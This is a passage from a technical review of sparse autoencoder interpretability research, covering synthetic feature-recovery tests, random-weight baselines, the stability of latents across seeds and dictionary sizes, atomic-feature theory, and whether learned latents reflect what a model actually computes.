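Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability if the number of dimensions is at least on the order of

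k ln(m/k)

where m is the number of features. For a million features with 100 active, this gives about 920 dimensions. Recovering the same features with a linear decoder would take about 20,000, according to Barin-Pacela and colleagues. A typical stream of 4,096 dimensions lies between the two, so a model could store features that a nonlinear method can recover and a linear probe cannot. The rule leaves out a constant factor, and Shi and colleagues warn that bounds of this kind depend on the decoder, the distribution of the features and the error one accepts.

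Learning the dictionary also requires varied data. If "red" and "triangle" always occurred together at the same strengths, every activation would contain only their sum, and no method could separate their directions. Features that vary independently provide this variety, though weaker conditions can be enough. Even when the data determine the dictionary, training may not find it, because a dictionary with merged or absorbed features can have a lower loss than the correct one.

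### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of latents and L0. In the first version of the test, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

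In the second version, some features were active on 6% of activations and others on only three in a million. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

The 7 to 9% recovery rate gives rare and common features equal weight. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an autoencoder that recovered exactly those features would have latents for about half of the features active in a typical activation. That is still a poor result, but less extreme than 7 to 9%.

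Good reconstruction is weak evidence of feature recovery in this setting, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a dictionary has 3,200 random directions, none of which matches a feature, and matching pursuit encodes an activation by adding one direction at a time. The best direction at each step has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with the remaining error, so each step removes about 12% of the remaining squared error. After 20 steps, the random dictionary would explain roughly 90% of the variance.

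The test is also hard by the rule above, because with 20 active features out of 3,200, k ln(m/k) is 20 × ln(160), or about 102, and the space has 100 dimensions. Even an encoder with the true directions would have trouble telling which features are active in a single activation. If all strengths are about 1, interference from the 20 active features adds noise of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 to each feature's reading. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then have a reading above 1, the typical reading of an active feature.

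TopK's success shows that the other three types did not have to fail. The directions could be learned, presumably because training averages over many activations. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because their test's features were independent and a language model's are not. But a language model may have more dimensions relative to the number the rule requires, which would make recovery easier.

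### A benchmark with correlated features and a hierarchy

SynthSAEBench's standard dataset has more spare dimensions, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 features active. The rule gives about 210 dimensions for these values, so the dataset has 3.7 times as many. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the dataset's feature directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

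The features range in frequency from 40% to 0.05%, and many are mildly correlated. Two-thirds belong to 128 trees in which each parent has four children, only one of which can be active at a time. The autoencoders have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because autoencoders trained on language models probably also have fewer latents than the models have features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder on 200 million activations each. The best F1 score, from a Matryoshka autoencoder, was about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most frequent features had an average F1 score of 0.974, so nearly all the information was available even to a linear method. Matryoshka autoencoders also had the best directions, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Autoencoders that encode by matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor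 directions and F1 scores.

The researchers then changed one property of the data at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Stronger correlation between features | For most types, explained variance rose and F1 fell slightly |
| More complex patterns of correlation | Almost none |
| Trees with six levels and two children per parent | The same ranking of autoencoders |
| Fewer dimensions, so more overlap | Explained variance fell, except for matching pursuit, where it rose while F1 and the match of directions fell |
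| More variable feature strengths | Directions improved, F1 fell |

The effect of correlation is what one would expect if latents mix features that occur together, but it was small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that overlap and the hierarchy matter more. The experiment with deeper trees can't confirm this for the hierarchy, because it doesn't include a comparison with data without trees.

The matching pursuit result follows from the same arithmetic as the random dictionary result. The best of 4,096 random directions removes less than 2% of the squared error in one step in 768 dimensions, and about 5% in 256 dimensions. The more the directions overlap, the better matching pursuit can reconstruct an activation from the wrong directions. Matching pursuit returned the correct values in the earlier example with three directions in a plane, but that dictionary was already correct.

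L1 autoencoders did poorly on most of these tests, but they learned the best directions when feature strengths varied a lot, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why.

### The wrong number of active latents

Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision in SynthSAEBench. Some of this is unavoidable when an activation contains 34 features, since having 100 active latents leaves at least 66 of them without a feature of their own, while having only 15 leaves at least 19 of the features without a latent.

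L0 also affects the directions. An earlier paper by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, *Sparse but Wrong*, argues that an incorrect L0 leads an autoencoder to learn incorrect features. Too small a budget of active latents can cause hedging, just as too small a dictionary can. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of autoencoder on SynthSAEBench with two budgets, one below the true value of 34 and one far above it. The table gives the average cosine similarity between true and learned features:

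| Type | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

In these runs, setting L0 too low damaged the directions more than setting it too high. Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, so a researcher who mainly wants directions could choose a high one, but would then have to distrust many of the latents active on any one token.

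Matryoshka came last here, although it had the best directions in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. The two groups used different training settings and measured similarity differently. A ranking of architectures from one synthetic test may not hold in another.

### What a one-pass encoder loses

An autoencoder calculates all latent values in one step. Sparse coding instead searches for the best latent values separately for each activation. A common algorithm, FISTA, starts with all values at zero, measures the reconstruction error, adjusts the values to reduce it, subtracts a little from each to apply the L1 penalty, and repeats.

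In the example with three directions at 120 degrees, the one-pass encoder returned (0.5, 0.5, 0) when the first two features were active at strength 1. If we reconstruct the activation from this code and apply the same encoder to the error, it adds 0.25 to each of the first two values, giving (0.75, 0.75, 0). Repeating this step gives (0.875, 0.875, 0), and further repetitions approach the correct (1, 1, 0). With an L1 penalty, the first two values would settle slightly below 1.

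Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured how much this matters. They generated activations in 768 dimensions with an average of 60 active features, all equally common. After training each autoencoder, they kept its dictionary fixed and recalculated the codes with FISTA. The last two columns give the correlation between the latents' values and the true strengths of the matched features:

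| Type | True features | Cosine similarity of directions | Correlation, one pass | Correlation, FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU with L1 | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU with L1 | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU with L1 | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
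| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The one-pass encoder did much worse than FISTA when the dictionary was nearly correct. With 3,072 features, FISTA raised the L1 autoencoder's correlation by 0.14 and its explained variance from 66% to 89%, with slightly fewer active latents. The better search barely helped when the dictionary was wrong. TopK, the best type in Korznikov and colleagues' test, did much worse than L1 with 6,144 features or more.

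Barin-Pacela and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by testing autoencoders on combinations of features absent from the training data. In a small version of the test, the training data pair feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, while the test data pair 1 with 3. The autoencoders did poorly, and running FISTA on their learned dictionaries did not fix this. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly at every size they tried. They therefore attribute the failure to the learned dictionary rather than the encoder.

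The encoder may still be partly responsible for the bad dictionary, because each training step adjusts the directions using the encoder's values. Choi and colleagues removed the encoder and ran FISTA throughout training. Their method, ConSDL, recovered directions and values almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings, including those with 12,288 features and very uneven frequencies. ConSDL also readjusts the values of the selected latents without the L1 penalty and discourages active latents from having similar directions. Replacing the encoder with FISTA may not be enough on its own, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues had also used FISTA throughout training, and their dictionaries got worse as the number of features grew.

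There is some evidence that per-input codes help with language models. For Gemma 2 2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that per-input codes were better than TopK autoencoder codes for classifying texts on all eight datasets. For Pythia-70M, theirs was the only unsupervised method that beat a probe on the original activations. The disadvantage is that each activation needs many steps instead of one.

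Chen, Sheen and colleagues, in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, keep the one-pass encoder but replace the sparsity penalty with a method that adjusts each latent's bias during training, so that the latent is active rarely, but not so rarely that it dies. They prove that this method recovers every feature if the activations are random sparse mixtures of features and meet certain other conditions, and they describe this as the first such guarantee for training an autoencoder. They also report good results with a more practical version on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The guarantee cannot be assumed to hold for those models, because nobody can check whether their activations meet the conditions.

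### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values:

- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary directions are random and never change.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder rows are random. Training can change only the thresholds and the dictionary.

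They compared these with fully trained autoencoders at two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. They used 32 latents per dimension and 500 million tokens of text. The results below are for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Classification with the best latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
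| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The classification score is the accuracy of a probe that uses a single latent to detect a property such as a text's topic. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test transfers latent values between the tokens of two cities to change one fact and leave the others alone. For example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

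Korznikov and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to score automated descriptions of 200 latents from each autoencoder. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The paper concludes that the random baselines match trained autoencoders and that current measures cannot certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The first claim is too strong, because no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on everything. The frozen decoder comes closest in classification and the soft-frozen one in editing. In the paper's statistical tests, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 in classification and 20 of 30 in editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a real difference could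 easily fail to reach significance.

The editing scores for the other two layers give little evidence about whether the baselines match the trained autoencoders. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since every unrelated fact would stay the same. The trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, so they made hardly any successful edits.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can have the form

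d = 0.8r + 0.6v

where v is any direction perpendicular to r. If v is a feature, this latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.09 for the best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's stream. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the starting directions have practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of a given feature. This is correct, but a latent that has moved partway towards a feature has still learned something about it. When they allowed less movement, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With directions that could not move at all, it was about 0.56.

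The frozen decoder is a stricter control only for scores that depend on the decoder directions. The encoder trained with it can still learn to respond to French text, even if the direction attached to that latent is random. Classification and automated descriptions use only the latents' values, so high scores on them are expected. The frozen encoder has tens of thousands of random rows, and some will correlate with a given topic by chance. A good score for the best of 73,728 latents can therefore be due to the size of the dictionary.

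An accuracy of 0.72 with one latent, or a clear description, still does not show that the latent's direction is a feature of the model, because a latent with a random direction can do almost as well. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the measures, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new type of sparse autoencoder and reporting the gap between it and the baselines on each measure.

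They also found that frozen versions of TopK did well on real activations, and inferred that its good recovery on synthetic data was an artefact of that setting. This doesn't follow, because if these measures can't detect whether an autoencoder has recovered features, a small gap between the frozen and trained versions is no evidence that TopK failed to recover features.

### Randomly initialised transformers

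Another control replaces the language model's weights with random numbers. Heap and colleagues found that this often leaves automated interpretability scores about the same. Korznikov and colleagues list this result among the documented limitations of sparse autoencoders, as evidence that they find spurious features.

One reply is that these latents may describe the activations correctly, because the random network preserves structure from the text. An untrained transformer still gives each token its own embedding, so an autoencoder can learn a direction for the word "ended", and the description "the word 'ended'" accurately predicts when that latent is active. Untrained attention also copies mixtures of earlier tokens, so some latents could respond to context.

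On this account, the latents match real directions in the activations and are not artefacts of the dictionary. But an untrained model has not learned to use those directions, so a high interpretability score for a trained model doesn't show that training created the feature or that later layers respond to it. Better evidence would be a latent whose description goes beyond the words themselves, such as one for sarcasm in many different phrasings, and which has no equivalent in autoencoders trained on the random network.

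### Which benchmark scores track recovery

Scores that are high for random baselines may still rank trained autoencoders correctly. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this for three measures from SAEBench. He trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, built artificial versions of SAEBench's tasks from the known features, and checked whether autoencoders with better directions got better scores.

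Sparse probing classifies activations using a few latents. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for detecting one class and checks that this harms the detection of other classes less. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a biased classifier, for example one that confuses profession with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the latents for the unwanted property. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the match of the directions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Sparse probing used 1, 4 or 16 latents, and the other two measures removed 10, 100 or 500:

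| Measure | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked recovery reasonably well but firing F1 less closely, probably because a probe can set its own threshold and ignore weak false activations. It also reached its ceiling early at 16 latents. Nearly every autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine similarity of their directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

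TPP scores with 10 latents, the standard setting, were unrelated to the quality of the directions. On SCR, an ideal autoencoder built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones at the standard setting of 10 latents, though SCR otherwise looks acceptable there. When Chanin trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, both scores with 500 latents got worse as training went on. He advises against using either measure.

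Chanin also ran each test five times on one unchanged autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B to measure how much the scores vary by chance. For sparse probing with one latent, two single-run scores have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoder and their frozen decoder differed by 0.03. Averaging over three runs makes their comparison somewhat more precise, but the two may appear to match partly because the measure is too noisy to separate them. A newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, lowers the threshold to 0.004. Chanin found it the most reliable of the measures he tested, though it still separated close variants of the same architecture poorly.

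Automated interpretability and causal editing gave fairly stable results when repeated, with thresholds of 0.016 for interpretability and 0.004 for the combined editing score. But Chanin could not check either method against known features, because automated interpretability requires text to describe and causal editing requires a language model to edit.

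## Repeating the training with other seeds, sizes and data

Researchers can also test a language model's dictionary by training the autoencoder again with one thing changed, such as the random seed that sets its initial weights, the number of latents or the training text. They then count how many of the original latents recur in the new dictionary. A latent that arose only by chance in one run is unlikely to appear in the next.

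### Matching latents between dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires first matching their latents. The simplest rule matches each latent to the one in the other dictionary whose direction has the highest cosine similarity. A stricter rule gives every latent a different partner and maximizes the total similarity. The two rules usually produce nearly the same matches.

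A latent then counts as recurring if the similarity is above a threshold, often 0.7. Chance rarely produces such a match. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the best of 32,768 random directions has a similarity of only about 0.15 with a given latent. But a threshold of 0.7 allows angles of up to about 46 degrees, so latents with real differences can still match. For example, a merged latent for "red triangle" has a similarity of 0.71 with a latent for "red" and with one for "triangle", so it would match both.

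Latents can also pass the threshold when their positions are arbitrary. Suppose two runs each cover a circle, such as the time of day, with twelve evenly spaced latents, but the second run places them at different times. Every latent still has a counterpart within 15 degrees, or a similarity of at least about 0.97, so all twelve count as recurring. Raising the threshold would exclude some of these matches, but also latents that differ only through small training errors.

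Researchers can also match latents by the correlation between their activations on the same texts. The two measures mostly agree for close matches, but they can disagree when absorption affects a parent latent.

### Other seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and dictionary direction both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other autoencoder. For two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B.

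With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one run still had no counterpart in the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so some latents must recur in almost every run and others in almost none. Some of the latents without counterparts were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. Its nearest match in another run had a similarity of 0.10.

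In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, and calculated the share of the other 95 runs in which each latent reappeared. The average was about 75%, well above the 42% for Pythia, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only dictionary directions and used dictionaries half as large. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds falls as dictionaries grow.

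Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
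| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Latents from L1 autoencoders recurred most, even compared with those from a TopK autoencoder that explained about the same variance. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1. A likely reason is that when two dictionaries reconstruct an activation equally well using at most k latents, the TopK loss is the same for both, but the L1 loss is lower for the one whose latent values have the smaller sum.

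The share of unstable latents also fell with depth. With TopK dictionaries of the same size, it was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. Longer training reduced the share only up to a point, and about 8% of latents at layer 7 of GPT-2 were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's weights with random numbers, the share of latents that recurred across runs fell sharply, but the automated descriptions of many latents still scored well. One reply to a similar finding by Heap and colleagues was that such latents may follow real directions in the untrained network, such as its token embeddings. Every run could learn those directions, so the fall in recurrence is evidence against this reply. The evidence isn't conclusive, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 token embeddings and each dictionary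 of 16,384 latents could represent a different subset of them.

### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

The unstable latents in GPT-2 mattered less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones from the reconstruction. Removing the unstable ones still reduced the variance explained and worsened the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

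The descriptions of stable and unstable latents also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents, as in "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", but in only 11% of those of stable latents. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable latents and 32% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable from the description alone in 88 of 100 cases, where guessing would give 50.

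Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions spanned much the same space in each run, although the individual directions did not recur. The main dimensions of one run's unstable directions accounted for other runs' unstable directions almost as well as for its own. Much of this overlap would occur by chance, because the space is large. By their measure, the unstable directions spread over 59 to 65% of the stream's dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500 of 768, and a subspace of 500 dimensions would contain about 65% of the squared length of a random vector.

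A classifier gives stronger evidence that instability affects particular regions of the activation space rather than latents at random. Gerasimov and colleagues trained it on one run to recognise unstable latents from their directions, then applied it to another run. Its F1 score was between 0.67 and 0.73, about the same as within the original run, whereas labelling every latent unstable would score at most about 0.2.

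They suggest that the model stores several features in a small subspace and that each run learns different directions to describe it. To show that this can happen, they generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features recurred in nearly every run, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

A different choice of directions within the plane cannot fully explain this low figure. Even three latents spread evenly around a plane come within 46 degrees of three-quarters of all directions in it, so if the learned latents had all lain in the plane, most would have counted as recurring. Many must therefore have had large components outside it, perhaps because they mixed in other features. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their model shows only one possible mechanism and may not explain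 every unstable latent.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK autoencoder, and the average score of its descriptions rose from 0.82 to 0.85. But some latents moved towards less reproducible directions during this training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

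### Larger dictionaries

Ideally, training with another seed would give the same dictionary in a different order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dictionary keeps the latents of a smaller one and adds new ones. They trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. For dictionaries of equal size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7.

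Stitching compares autoencoders of different sizes by inserting a latent from the larger one into the smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the stitched autoencoder is representing the same information twice, and the new latent should replace an old one instead. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary mostly lowered the error, and more similar ones mostly raised it. In two Gemma 2 2B autoencoders, the boundary was about 0.4. The right threshold therefore depends on the model and the dictionaries, so shares of latents measured at a threshold of 0.7 are hard to compare across models.

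Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of those 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the larger autoencoder's error rose by 0.29 from its usual level, while the smaller one's rose by 0.59. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some of the information in those activations, rather than capturing it more coarsely.

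Other latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents of a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". This led Leask and colleagues to use the second autoencoder mentioned earlier, which breaks dictionary directions into parts. Its 2,304 directions were similar to those of an ordinary autoencoder with 3,072 latents. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

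Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible units, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task. Their experiments support this for the sizes they tried, but don't show what would happen in dictionaries with far more than 98,304 latents. Nor do they show what would happen with more latents active at once, because the average L0 stayed between 35 and 44 at every size.

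### More training text

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million activations, but 29% did after 50 million. After 25 million, the model's predictions from the reconstructions were already close to those from the reference's reconstructions. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well with far less data than its latents need to stabilize. Two runs on all 500 million activations would not match completely either, so the 29% should be judged against a maximum below 100%.

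Ghosh and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the latents of two runs will match if both runs have the same objective, training reaches the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The seed experiments used identical data and objectives, so the mismatches must arise because training stops at different solutions or because several solutions are equally good. More text would fix neither problem, which is consistent with the plateau of 8% in GPT-2.

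### The atomic-feature theory

These results have led many researchers to doubt that a language model has one correct list of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such a list could exist even though the dictionaries vary. They postulate a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features with positive strengths. They also postulate that the feature directions satisfy a version of restricted isometry, so each activation has only one such description.

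From this, Peng and colleagues derive a uniqueness theorem. Suppose that any K features can occur together, with strengths that vary freely. Then no other dictionary that meets the condition on directions, however large, can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active latents. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active latents on some activations. A dictionary with the same size and the same K must contain the same features, so they call these features atomic.

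The theorem depends on its assumption about strengths. If colours and shapes always had strength 1, nine merged latents such as "blue square" could describe three colours and three shapes with one active latent instead of two. If the strengths vary independently, the sums of "blue" and "square" fill a two-dimensional region, which no finite number of single directions can cover. The theorem therefore excludes fixed strengths, the case where merging helps most.

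A practical dictionary has too few latents to represent every feature. Under Peng and colleagues' recovery principle, it still recovers the most common ones if it uses the right K and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Specifically, a dictionary with m latents recovers any feature whose frequency is at least a constant C times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. As m grows, the dictionary keeps those features and adds rarer ones.

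The guarantee is weak. Suppose a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so the tenth most common feature is a hundredth as frequent as the first. The features beyond rank m then have a combined frequency of about 1/m times that of the first feature. Even if C were only 1, the theorem would guarantee that a dictionary of 4,096 latents recovers only the 64 most common features. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that far more are recovered, but the theorem doesn't predict how many.

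The theory also predicts that general features can disappear and return as the dictionary grows. Suppose "pet" is always active together with either "dog" or "cat". With one latent, the best direction is close to "pet". With two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active on all pets. With three, the dictionary can have a latent for each feature, and "pet" returns. This assumes that the autoencoder can activate two latents for one animal without a penalty. An L1 penalty would still favour the merged latents even with three available, for the same reason that it favours absorption.

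### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors of about 90 million texts.

For the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions in the Google model and 69% in the Nvidia model had a match in every larger dictionary, at a threshold of 0.7. Matching latents by when they fired, instead of by direction, gave 60% and 66%. Latents that fired more often were more likely to have such a match, as the recovery principle predicts.

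They next trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five different mixtures of texts. Any two dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the median overlap was 1% and the maximum was 15%. Only two of the ten pairs of mixtures had no dataset in common, so some of the overlap reflects shared texts. But the dictionaries from those two pairs also shared at least 26% of their directions.

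The third test used known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. At every level, the best single latents identified the categories most accurately in the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some general latents still disappeared and then returned as the dictionary grew. In the Google model's dictionary with 512 latents, the best latent for words starting with "a" was active on at least 88% of the words in each of four subgroups, such as those starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the best latent was active on only 24% of the "ab" words and 34% of the "ap" words. With 131,072, it was active on at least 93% of the words in each subgroup.

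However, Peng and colleagues had also raised the number of active latents, from 32 in the small dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in the small ones too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, the return of the "a" latent is weak evidence for the three stages in the pet example, which depend on dictionary size.

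### Comparing the findings

Peng and colleagues found that latents of a small dictionary persist in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contain latents missing from smaller ones. These results are compatible, since a dictionary that kept its common features and added rarer ones as it grew would produce both. The seed experiments partly fit this explanation, because unstable latents tend to be rarer.

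Other findings fit the postulate less well. If a TopK autoencoder allows too few active latents, raising k should bring its latents closer to the atomic features and make different runs agree more. But in GPT-2, the share of unstable latents more than doubled between k = 32 and k = 80. The true K could be below 32 at that layer, or the postulate might not hold there.

The postulate may hold better for text embeddings than for residual streams, since Zhang and McCoy's additive formula for simple sentences fitted embedding models much better than language models. A residual-stream vector also has to support next-token prediction, and it holds information about the current token and its position that a summary of a whole text can omit. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test. Leask and colleagues' eight GPT-2 dictionaries could be used for a first check of persistence,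 although they all have a similar L0.

Even if the theory holds for residual streams, the recovery principle favours features common in the training data. A feature that occurs only at the last token of certain prompts could therefore be among the last to appear. If a latent does not recur, that is weak evidence that it is an artefact, because two dictionaries may have room for different rare features.

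### Errors that recur

A latent that recurs can still be wrong, because every run may have the same bias. If "red" and "triangle" often occur together in the training text, the L1 penalty favors merging them, so every run will produce the same "red triangle" latent. Absorption can recur in the same way. So the high stability of L1 autoencoders doesn't prove that their latents are more accurate. Nanda's very rare latents also recurred with other seeds, but training seems to produce such a group in any case.

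Changing the seed cannot expose such biases, so the researcher has to change what is suspected of causing them. The retraining test for merged latents does this by varying λ or the training text. Even a latent that still appears after these changes could come from a bias that all the autoencoders share, such as one caused by their one-step encoder.

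## Testing whether the model computes with the recovered features

A latent can recur in every run and have an accurate description, yet match nothing that the model's later layers use. For example, a model that draws animals on request might use its first thirty layers to reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its next thirty to draw whatever those numbers describe. If the fifty numbers have perpendicular directions and all equal 1 for a giraffe, an autoencoder with one latent for each number has an L1 penalty of 50λ, while one with a single latent for the whole combination has a penalty of √50 λ, about 7.1λ. An autoencoder trained on the second half of the model would therefore tend to learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant" rather than for the fifty numbers, and a larger one might add "fat giraffe".

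The layers that draw the image do not need the concept of a giraffe. They would draw a unicorn if someone set the fifty numbers to suitable values, even if the training data contained no unicorns, and a list of animals would not explain how they can do that.

### Structure in the activations and in the computation

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the general argument that features of the activations can differ in several ways from features of the model. Features of the activations compactly describe the vectors at one layer, while features of the model give the simplest account of how the whole model computes. Training an autoencoder on one layer searches for the first kind.

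The data may have structure that the model does not use. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and the point (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve, but the model processes them without using that relationship. Its activations still follow the curve, so an autoencoder can learn latents for different parts of the curve even though no later computation depends on the curve. Real text contains far more statistical regularities than any model can use, and some of the unused ones will show up in its activations.

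The model may also divide the same information differently than the autoencoder does. If it stores colour and shape along separate directions, we can't tell from the activations alone whether later layers read "red" and "square" separately or respond to red squares as a unit. The sparser code isn't necessarily the one the model uses. One latent for "red square" is sparser than two, but if three colours and three shapes are present and every combination has a latent, nine combined latents are active instead of six separate ones.

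Another difference arises when several neurons together compute one function. Suppose an MLP approximates x² with three neurons:

ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

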